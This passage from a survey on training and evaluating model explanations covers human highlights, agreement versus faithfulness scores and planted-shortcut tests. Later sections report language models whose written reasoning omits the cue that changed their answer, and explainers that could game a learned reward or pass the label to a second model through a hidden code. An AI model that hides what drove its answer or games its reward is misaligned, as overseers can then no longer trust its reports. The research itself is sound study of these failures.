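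Adding highlights to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. With 800 reviews, all highlighted, accuracy was 89.3%, roughly the same as with 1,600 reviews and no highlights. Most annotators took about twice as long to mark reasons as to choose a label alone, so highlighting was about as good a use of their time as labelling more reviews.

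The classifier still needed the rest of the text. Accuracy fell when the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on reviews without the highlights, and fell further when they trained one on the highlights alone.

Ten years later, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reversed the annotation. People mark what should *not* matter, and the penalty applies to the gradients there:

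loss = task loss + λ₁ × Σ (A_nd × gradient_nd)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

A_nd is 1 if feature d (a pixel, for example) should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient measures how much a small change in that feature would alter the sum of the model's log probabilities over all classes. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at relevant features, because a model that gives its answer a high probability can have small gradients everywhere.

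They tested this on tiny artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every training batch included them.

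Ross and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a dataset of handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without the squares. They report that penalising reliance on the squares solved the problem.

The annotations in these experiments are exact because the researchers built the shortcuts themselves. Ordinary highlights are less suitable for this kind of penalty. The original film-review highlights leave out roughly 60% of what exhaustive annotators marked, so treating every unmarked word as irrelevant would penalise the model for relying on real evidence. Ross and colleagues allow for some imprecision by discouraging the use of marked features instead of deleting them.

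### Learning to highlight as people do

DeYoung and colleagues trained a two-part model with and without human highlights. One part selects words and the other predicts the label from the selected words alone. In the version with highlights, an extra loss penalises the selector when its choices differ from the words the annotators highlighted.

Training with human highlights raised token F1 on e-SNLI from 0.38 to 0.69, but lowered it slightly on film reviews, from 0.32 to 0.29. Label prediction hardly changed on either dataset (F1 was 0.917 with highlights and 0.903 without on e-SNLI, and 0.914 with and 0.920 without on film reviews). On three other datasets, the version trained without highlights had a token F1 of zero, apparently because its training had failed, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the value of human data.

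One likely reason for the large gain on e-SNLI is that its annotators had to follow rules about which sentence to mark. A selector trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn these rules, which raises its agreement score whether or not the rules reflect good reasons.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two networks that classify a film review by a weighted sum of its sentences. One learned the weights from Zaidan and colleagues' highlights, and the other from the review labels alone. Each network's explanation was the three sentences with the largest weights. Crowd workers saw both explanations of the same review and chose the one that better supported the label.

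They preferred the network trained on highlights for 43% of reviews and the other network for 20%, and judged the explanations equal for 36%. In the examples that Strout and colleagues give, the network trained without highlights tended to select sentences about the plot, while the other selected opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Accuracy was 90.0% with highlights and 88.5% without, a difference of only three of the 200 test reviews. Both figures come from the best of several training runs.

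The workers saw only the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at the reviews that both got wrong, they noticed that the network trained on highlights tended to select sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other selected more sentences that supported the correct one. There were too few cases for a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, explanation supervision could make a wrong answer look better justified, and a user might be less likely to notice the mistake.

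### Accuracy and agreement

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, varied the weight of the second term to see what agreement costs in accuracy. They use a loss that compares the human highlight with random words from the same text:

highlight loss = −log [ exp(g(human highlight)) / Σ exp(g(candidate)) ]

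Here g is the model's raw score for the correct class, and the candidates are the human highlight and two random selections. If all three get the same score, the highlight loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the human highlight scores 2 and the others score 0, the loss falls to 0.24. The total loss is w₁ times the task loss plus w₂ times the highlight loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1. An algorithm chose 30 settings of the weights, and the researchers then picked a good compromise by hand for each model and dataset.

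The table shows how five of these nine models differ from the same model trained on labels alone. Plausibility is the area under the precision-recall curve for LIME explanations scored against human highlights. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in every column.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
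|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech, word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweet sentiment, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Plausibility rose for all nine models, but by less than 1.5 points for seven of them. Since the researchers picked the models using test results, some of the smallest gains may be due to chance. The trade-off with accuracy is clearest in the word-count model, which gained seven points of plausibility but lost more than nine points of accuracy.

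The increase in sufficiency is much larger than the change in plausibility, but training may explain part of the increase. Unlike ordinary models, these models were trained on highlights alone as well as on full texts, so they had practice with fragments.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers shouldn't pursue plausibility, because an explainer trained to convince people may justify a decision with reasons the model didn't use. Resck and colleagues answer that they train only the classifier and leave the explainer, LIME, unchanged, so a more plausible explanation should mean that the classifier now relies on more sensible words. This argument holds only as far as LIME is faithful, which they acknowledge assuming.

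Results for images suggest that training can increase agreement without lowering accuracy. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image networks with people and found that the more accurate networks were less aligned with human strategies. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of this work, the pattern held across three datasets, including the ClickMe maps of the image regions that people find informative. Fel and colleagues then added a training routine, the neural harmonizer, that aligns a network's strategy with the human one. It improved both alignment and accuracy.

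Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off must exist because a model with a fixed architecture can't bring its explanations closer to human highlights without leaving its optimum. This holds for the loss on the training data. Accuracy on new data can still rise if the human explanations steer the model away from patterns that hold only in the training set, as it did for five of Resck and colleagues' nine models. The trade-off across existing networks, which became more accurate without becoming more human-like, also doesn't show that training them to be more human-like would reduce their accuracy.

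### Whether the human content causes the gain

If accuracy rises after training on human explanations, the model may have learned from their content, or the extra loss term may have helped regardless of that content. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human explanations with useless ones.

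They studied two methods of training models to answer questions about images. HINT penalises a model if its gradients rank the image regions in a different order from the human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected. SCR uses people's written explanations to identify influential regions and penalises a model that is more sensitive to other regions. Both had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, if the answer to "how many" questions was usually "two" in training, a model that had learned to say "two" without using the image would do badly on those questions in the test.

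For the irrelevant version, Shrestha and colleagues inverted the importance scores, so the model learned to look where people had not looked. For the random version, they drew new scores on every pass through the data. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) | HINT, training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
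| Chosen by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 |

HINT did no better when trained on human explanations than when trained on useless image regions. The versions trained on useless regions also got nearly the same questions right and wrong as the human version, with about 90% overlap. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss term works by damaging what the model has learned about common answers, which would explain why training accuracy falls. To test this, they dropped the image regions and added a term that pushes the model's score for every answer towards zero. With this term applied to 1% of the data, test accuracy was 48.9%.

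The human maps did bring the explanations slightly closer to people's. Shrestha and colleagues checked how often the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. With human data, this was true for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and it was less common with irrelevant or random regions. But the human content didn't produce the gain in accuracy, and a study that reported only the two improvements would have made it look as though one had caused the other.

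Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that these are unfair tests of the methods. A typical question-answering model receives a set of features extracted from the image, and these often fail to represent what is there. If a question is about an umbrella and the features for that region don't describe one, a human map that points to the region can't help. Reich and Schultz show that the methods can be much more effective when the relevant content is available in training and testing. This is a good reason not to conclude that human maps are useless in general, but it doesn't show that the maps caused the original 8-to-10-point gains, which random regions reproduced under the same conditions.

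Ross and colleagues' artificial images provide clearer evidence that an annotation's content can matter. The network switched to the top-row rule because the penalty applied specifically to the corners. A general penalty on all gradients would not have singled out one rule. The annotation marked the exact shortcut the network was using, whereas in VQA-CPv2 the shortcut is in the wording of the question, which a map of the image doesn't mark.

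The evidence from Zaidan and colleagues' reviews is less direct. They didn't try random highlights, so some of their gain could come from the extra constraints themselves. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights generated by a program helped sentiment classification as much as human ones, which suggests that even if the content of the highlights matters for this task, it doesn't have to come from a person.

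### Optimising explanations without a reference

Researchers can also train for what an explanation is supposed to achieve and leave out the human reference. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for models whose outputs people can predict quickly. They maximise

p(X | M) × p(M)

where p(X | M) is high if model M classifies the data X accurately, and p(M) is higher the less time people need to work out the model's prediction. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, with a task loss and a second term as before, but the second term now comes from a stopwatch.

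Every measurement of p(M) requires a user study, so the researchers first trained 500 decision trees that were all accurate enough. They timed people on one tree at a time and estimated the times for the others from their similarity to trees already tested. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

estimated time − uncertainty

A tree estimated at 13 seconds with an uncertainty of 4 would come before one estimated at 12 seconds with an uncertainty of 1, because it could be much faster.

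Over ten rounds, response times fell on both datasets tested with people. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and at trees that use few features on the census data. If Lage and colleagues had defined "interpretable" in advance as "few nodes", they would have optimised the wrong measure for the census data. In simulations, they treated one such measure as the truth and optimised another, and the model that was best by the true measure sometimes ranked far down the list. Computing the true measure on a few examples could work better than computing the wrong one precisely.

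The participants were machine-learning researchers. In a pilot study, crowd workers' times varied too much for the search to be practical. Predicting a model's output quickly is also only one use of an explanation. Lage and colleagues chose it because they had no particular application in mind.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, replace the people with a second model. A "student" network learns to imitate a classifier's predictions and, during training, to match the explanations of those predictions. The researchers then adjust the explainer, but not the classifier, so that the student imitates the classifier better on new examples, where it gets no explanations. For film reviews, the explainer consists of 48 adjustable weights, one for each of the classifier's attention heads (components that each compute their own attention weights).

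With 1,000 training examples, student models without explanations matched the classifier's prediction 83.4% of the time. Students that learned from the average of all attention heads reached 85.7%, and those with the optimised explainer reached 92.6%. The optimised explanations were also closer to human highlights, although training had not used those highlights. Their area under the curve (the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one) was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads and 0.75 for the single best head, which was picked using human highlights.

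Fernandes and colleagues conclude that usefulness to a student is a good proxy for plausibility. Their other results fit this conclusion less well. With 2,000 examples, attention from the last layer produced students that were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for one gradient method, but the gradient method agreed better with human highlights (0.65 against 0.61).

A student can also learn from signals that mean nothing to a person. Fernandes and colleagues describe earlier explainers that learned to highlight only punctuation or common function words as a code for the label, which revealed the answer without giving a reason for it. Fernandes and colleagues reduce this risk by withholding explanations during the test, so the student can't read the label from them.

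### Rewarding a language model for its explanations

The reward can also come from a model trained on human ratings. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, use this approach to build an LLM judge from two small models. An explainer comments on a text, and a rating model reads the comments and predicts the rating a person gave. The explainer first learns to imitate a larger language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for comments that make the person's actual rating more probable:

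reward = log P(human rating | case, explanation)

If a comment raises the probability of the correct rating from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward rises from −1.20 to −0.51. People supply ratings but no explanations, so the reward does not measure how well the comments match human reasons.

The researchers checked the explanations separately, using another language model to accept or reject each one as useful based on whether it gave specific, relevant evidence and connected that evidence to the task. They tested this judge by replacing parts of some explanations with generic text.

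| Task | Correlation with human ratings, before → after reward training | Explanations accepted, before → after | Accepted with generic text inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.46 → 0.48 | 97.7% → 98.2% | 68.0% |
| Safety of an AI assistant | 0.66 → 0.71 | 83.7% → 84.6% | 33.8% |
| Book recommendations | 0.25 → 0.35 | 99.9% → 99.9% | 84.6% |

The predicted ratings improved, most for books, while the judged usefulness of the explanations stayed about the same. Ghari and colleagues take this as a sign that reward training did no harm. For books, however, the usefulness scores were already close to the maximum, so they could hardly improve. The judge also accepted 85% of the book explanations even after the researchers had partly replaced them with generic text, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

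An explainer can also earn the reward without giving better reasons. In the summary task, the explanation includes a numerical score for each criterion next to the comment. Adjusting those scores can make the human rating easier to predict even if the comments stay the same. The researchers also retrained the rating model on the explainer's output, so the two models could develop a code like the one based on punctuation. Removing the scores, or having a person predict the rating from the comments alone, would show how much of the gain comes from the reasons.

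### How a higher score can mean a worse explanation

Training against a score differs from using it to compare existing explanations, because training searches for explanations that score well and can find kinds that the score has never been tested on. Suppose people rate written explanations from 1 to 10. The ones they see have one, two or three sentences and get average ratings of 4, 5 and 6, because each sentence adds a real reason. Researchers fit a learned score to these ratings and get

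score = 3 + number of sentences

This is exactly right for all their data, and they then use it to reward a language model. There are only three good reasons to give, so any further sentences the model writes are padding, which readers dislike.

| Sentences | Learned score | Rating people would give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |

Going from one sentence to three improves both the score and the quality. Going from three to seven raises the score by 4 points but lowers the quality by 3, so training would appear to work best at seven sentences if we looked only at the score.

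The same can happen to faithfulness. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used their learned score to steer the RISE heat-map method, one explanation got a higher predicted rating but became much less faithful. An agreement score can also mislead training if the references are incomplete. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators could stop highlighting after the first few reasons, and a model that learns to do the same will gain agreement by leaving out evidence.

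An advantage of Lage and colleagues' procedure is that it collects new human ratings in every round, which can reveal the problem. But new ratings don't automatically repair the score. If the researchers in the example collect a rating for the five-sentence explanations and refit their straight line to all four averages, the line still rises by 0.23 points per sentence. Training would keep adding padding until the researchers chose a score that can both rise and fall as explanations get longer.

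## Experiments on whether agreement shows how the model decided

To find out whether agreement shows anything about how a model decides, researchers need a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on human explanations.

### The argument against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its output, so they can only judge whether the explanation is convincing. Using experts on the task doesn't help, because they have no better access to the model's calculations than anyone else.

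They also rule out human labels, because a test of faithfulness should work as well for a model's mistakes as for its successes. Human labels record what the model *should* have done, so a test based on them favours explanations that make the model look sensible.

They also do not accept users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. The system is useful, but its highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

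The distinction matters most when someone acts on the reasons given. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites experiments on reoffending, college admissions and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

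Tests on the model itself also rest on assumptions. Deletion tests, for example, assume that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false when some evidence is redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to find counterexamples to every explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others.

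### Four combinations of model and explanation

Agreement depends on whether the model's reasons resemble a person's and whether the explanation is faithful, and these can vary separately. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives the expected score for each case.

| Model's grounds | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
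| Human-like | high agreement | low agreement |
| Not human-like, such as a shortcut | low agreement | uncertain |

The table shows why Akhavan Rahnama's blame problem matters. If a low score comes from an unfaithful explanation, the explanation method needs replacing, but if it comes from the model's use of a shortcut, the model needs fixing.

Unfaithful explanations of human-like models don't always have low agreement with human explanations. If a separate component has learned to write like the annotators, as in the RVT model from e-ViL, its explanations can match the references regardless of what the model based its decision on.

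The digits with grey squares from Ross and colleagues show how a faithful explanation can get a low similarity score. If a network predicts the label from the shade of the square, its heat map should highlight the corner where the square sits. People would highlight the digit, so the overlap is zero. A heat map that traced the digit would score much better, although the network had hardly used the digit.

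Wang and Wang built an example from a linear model of handwritten digits. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so these products account exactly for its scores. They changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed most to the score of every class. Since every class gained the same amount, the predictions didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%. The example is less convincing as an example of a shortcut, because the corner pixel doesn't favour one digit over another. It does show that an agreement score can fall to zero while the model's decisions and the accuracy of the explanation stay the same.

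In another experiment, researchers made changes to photographs that people couldn't notice but that pushed an untrained network towards the correct labels. The network classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly. No human reference could include the changes it relied on, because people can't see them.

### Attention and LIME on the same models

DeYoung and colleagues applied three explanation methods (attention, gradients and LIME) to the same model on each ERASER dataset, so any difference in score comes from the explanation method. The table leaves out gradients and the two datasets with the longest documents, where the models did poorly. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better for both measures.

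| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
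| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention agrees with people much better than LIME does, but deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowers the model's confidence more. The same is true on MultiRC and CoS-E. On CoS-E, LIME agrees with people less than random scores do, yet its comprehensiveness is three times that of random scores. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME scores higher than attention on both agreement and comprehensiveness.

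Of the three methods, the one with the highest agreement also has the highest comprehensiveness on only two of the seven datasets, about as often as a method picked at random would. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may provide plausible but unfaithful explanations.

The comparison probably makes LIME look better than it is, because LIME and comprehensiveness both depend on how removing words changes the model's output. A fairer test needs cases where researchers know in advance the reason for the model's decision.

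### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) put the reason for the label into the training data. They supplemented ordinary film reviews and online comments with examples in which invented tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

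They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On new examples containing it, the models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance level. The models trained with the shortcut must therefore be relying on the invented tokens in these examples. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

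For each explanation method, Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network. These are some of the results for short film reviews:

| Explanation method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
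| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient × input finds the single token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each token's list of numbers into one score. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to assess faithfulness for particular models and tasks. They also suggest that LIME's lead in ERASER doesn't carry over to every test, although the two studies used different models. The results come from a single training run, and natural shortcuts are rarely as clear-cut as an invented token.

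A person asked to justify a positive label would mark words such as "superb", not an invented token, so a perfect explanation of the shortcut model would have no overlap with the human one. In about half the planted examples, the label also contradicts the review, so there may be no sensible human explanation.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did something similar with photographs of birds. They reassigned the labels at random, so the bird's appearance no longer predicted them. Then they altered the images with one label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network could predict the labels well only by using the alteration.

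Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all the importance in their heat maps should have fallen on the region that the alteration affected. SHAP did best, but when that region covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned it only 69% of the importance on average, compared with 40% for a random heat map. None of the five methods reliably assigned all the importance to the affected region.

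Zhou and colleagues also note that a network can use the absence of an alteration. If images with one label always have a watermark along the top edge, a clean top edge is good evidence for the other label. A correct explanation would then mark the clean edge, where people see nothing of interest.

Researchers can also test explanations by intervening inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adjusts 116 internal features and compares the effects with SHAP's scores. The correlation for the size of a feature's effect was 0.26 in one setting and 0.28 in another, but the correlation for its direction was near zero or not significant. An explanation can therefore be partly right about which features mattered without showing which output they supported.

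### Legal experts and human rights cases

Planted shortcuts are artificial, and people have no reason to expect them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* studies a realistic task, predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text, had an F1 of 0.77.

Two methods extracted highlights. MaRC searches for a highlight that is sufficient, comprehensive and short. ISR tries several explanation methods and lengths for each document and keeps the highlight whose removal changes the model's prediction most. A legal expert also marked the facts supporting a violation in ten cases where the Court had found one. A second expert then saw only the highlights and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

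| Source of the highlight | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | not assessed |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Many machine highlights were fragments, such as "stated that, based", and some cut off a key fact mid-sentence. The first expert marked whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the events in order. The researchers conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, even though its highlights had strong faithfulness scores.

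If the highlights are faithful, a good explanation of an unhumanlike model gets a low agreement score here. But the evidence for faithfulness is weaker than it looks, because each method did well on the property it optimises. MaRC searches for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and scored highest on both. ISR selects for something close to comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency was barely above random. In a different test, which removes the marked words and retrains the classifier, simple attention weights did better than either method.

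The second expert may also have been reacting to the form of the highlights, since a fragment can point to the right sentence and still be useless as legal evidence. The study is good evidence that these highlights wouldn't satisfy a lawyer, but weaker evidence that the classifier reasons differently from a lawyer. It also relies on ten cases and one assessor.

Three language models judged the same 30 sets of highlights. Llama 3.1 agreed most with the expert on sufficiency, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma 2 had a kappa of −0.03. Showing the models examples of the expert's assessments raised Gemma's agreement and lowered Llama's. Even a model that matched the expert perfectly would only reproduce an opinion about legal evidence. It could not test faithfulness, because neither the expert nor the model has access to what the classifier relied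 on.

### Stated reasoning and the cues that change an answer

Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it chose its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses four kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong answer: the opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code, and information from unauthorised access. A language model checks whether the response acknowledges the cue. For the professor cue, its instructions are to "look for any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation". This criterion is generous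 because a response that mentions the professor only to dismiss the advice would count.

Scoring explanations by their agreement with human ones would favor the less accurate explanations here. A model that switches to answer C because of the professor might write an ordinary argument for C, like one a person would write. "I chose C because a professor recommended it" would be more accurate but much less similar to any reference explanation that people wrote without seeing the cue.

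Models often leave such cues out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that reasoning models can fail to mention a hint that decided their answer. Li, Guo and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B whether a hint would change its answer. The hint changed the answer in roughly half the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6%. Since the model usually failed to report the hint's effect even when asked, the omission isn't only a matter of what a model includes in its reasoning.

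The training data may encourage this. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains models on arithmetic problems in which certain numbers give a direct clue to the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped reasoning steps more when a problem had such a clue.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) compares a model's stated reasons with what researchers can decode from its internal states. Its questions require two facts, so a good explanation should name the intermediate step. In one example, the model correctly answers "Germany" and explains the answer by naming the film director Wim Wenders, which is the right intermediate step but doesn't appear among the decoded states. The researchers call this an "explainer parrot". The explanation would match a human reference exactly, so agreement alone would not reveal a problem. In another example, the model names no intermediate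 step, although the correct one appears in its internal states. These comparisons are only as reliable as the decoding, which could miss something the model had used.

### Distance from people as evidence about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to using agreement scores to test the *explanation*. If another test has already shown that the explanation is faithful, the same score can be evidence of whether the *model* used human-like grounds. Wang and Wang argue that the purpose of explanations is to find cases where it didn't, so that developers can correct the model.

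An invented example shows how much depends on the separate test. Suppose half of a large group of classifiers use human-like grounds and half use shortcuts. Faithful explanations score high only for the first half, while unfaithful ones score high half the time whatever the classifier does. If f is the share of explanations that are faithful, then

P(human-like grounds, given a high score) = (1 + f) / 2

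A high score raises the probability of human-like grounds from 50% to 60% when f is 0.2, and from 50% to 97.5% when f is 0.95. Low scores are equally informative about shortcuts.

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) builds this division into a benchmark for graph neural networks, which make predictions from networks of connected items. Three of its measures test the explanation method, and agreement with human highlights tests the model. One of the three adds misleading connections to the training data, retrains the model, and checks whether the explanations include the added connections. It checks only items whose predictions changed as a result, because the change is evidence that the model used those connections.

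Shared Interest, a method that Boggust, Hoover and colleagues published in 2022, measures how much of the region people marked the heat map covers, and how much of the heat map lies inside that region. It then sorts the cases by these scores and by whether the model was right. A correct prediction with almost no overlap is worth inspecting, because the model may have used the background. A wrong prediction with high overlap suggests that the model used the right part of the image but identified it incorrectly. Someone with thousands of images can find such cases without looking at all of them.

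This is a good use of human explanations. The experiments with planted shortcuts don't count against it, but they show that the condition is hard to meet. If even the best heat-map method gives a planted region only 69% of the importance, some mismatches will come from the heat map. Others will come from references that leave out good evidence. Low agreement is therefore a reason to investigate a case, for example by changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

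### Aligned faithfulness

In a two-part model, a selector chooses words and a predictor sees only those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the resulting highlights can mislead, even though such models seem to satisfy the condition by design and DeYoung and colleagues regard their highlights as inherently faithful.

They imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has been trained on human highlights, so it doesn't highlight "Iran", which people would be reluctant to give as a reason. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which then gives the same answer. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. The highlight matches what a person would mark and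 accurately shows the predictor's input, but it doesn't show that the prediction depended on "Iran". Explanation supervision could encourage this behaviour because it penalises the selector less for choosing the word that people choose.

The *pattern* of the highlight can also pass information between the two parts. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the label from only the positions of the selected words. For one model, it was right on 69% of IMDB film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The design doesn't prevent the model's predictor from using the positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it did.

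Their remedy is to consider what people take an explanation to mean. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes causes of the decision. It has *aligned faithfulness* if the model's behaviour also matches what people infer from the explanation. Readers might take a highlight as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made, and the system should work the way they assume. Evaluation therefore involves people again, but to learn how they interpret a highlight rather than whether they would have marked the same words.

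Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that predicts a label from the full text, selects a highlight, and then verifies that the predictor gives the same label from the highlight alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and readers can safely treat the highlight as supporting evidence, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it contains all the evidence. In the Iran example, "disappointed" could pass the check if it is enough for a negative label by itself, even though "Iran" made the difference in the original decision.

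### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Another approach is to judge human and machine explanations by the same test, which is how well they predict the model. OpenAI did this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 looked at texts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and described what the neuron responds to. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other texts. The score depends on how well the predictions match:

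score = correlation(actual activations, predicted activations)

Suppose a neuron's activations are 9 for "Paris", 8 for "Chicago", 0 for "river" and 0 for "big". The description "city names" might lead to predictions of 9, 9, 0 and 0, and a score above 0.99. "Capital cities" might lead to 9, 0, 0 and 0, and a score of 0.64. If a person had written "capital cities", a score based on agreement with that person's description would favour the worse description. OpenAI also tested human-written descriptions, and both these and GPT-4's scored poorly in absolute terms.

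Li and colleagues use this kind of score on features inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained several models to describe the features, using descriptions from a public collection as examples. For one score in the table, a language model judges similarity to the existing description. For the other, a second model predicts activations from each description. Both scores are out of 100. Automated methods produced the existing descriptions, so they aren't human references, but comparing the two kinds of score is still informative.

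| Source of the description | Similarity to existing description | Prediction of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to describe its own features | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with its activations aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
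| Existing description | 100 | 43.3 |

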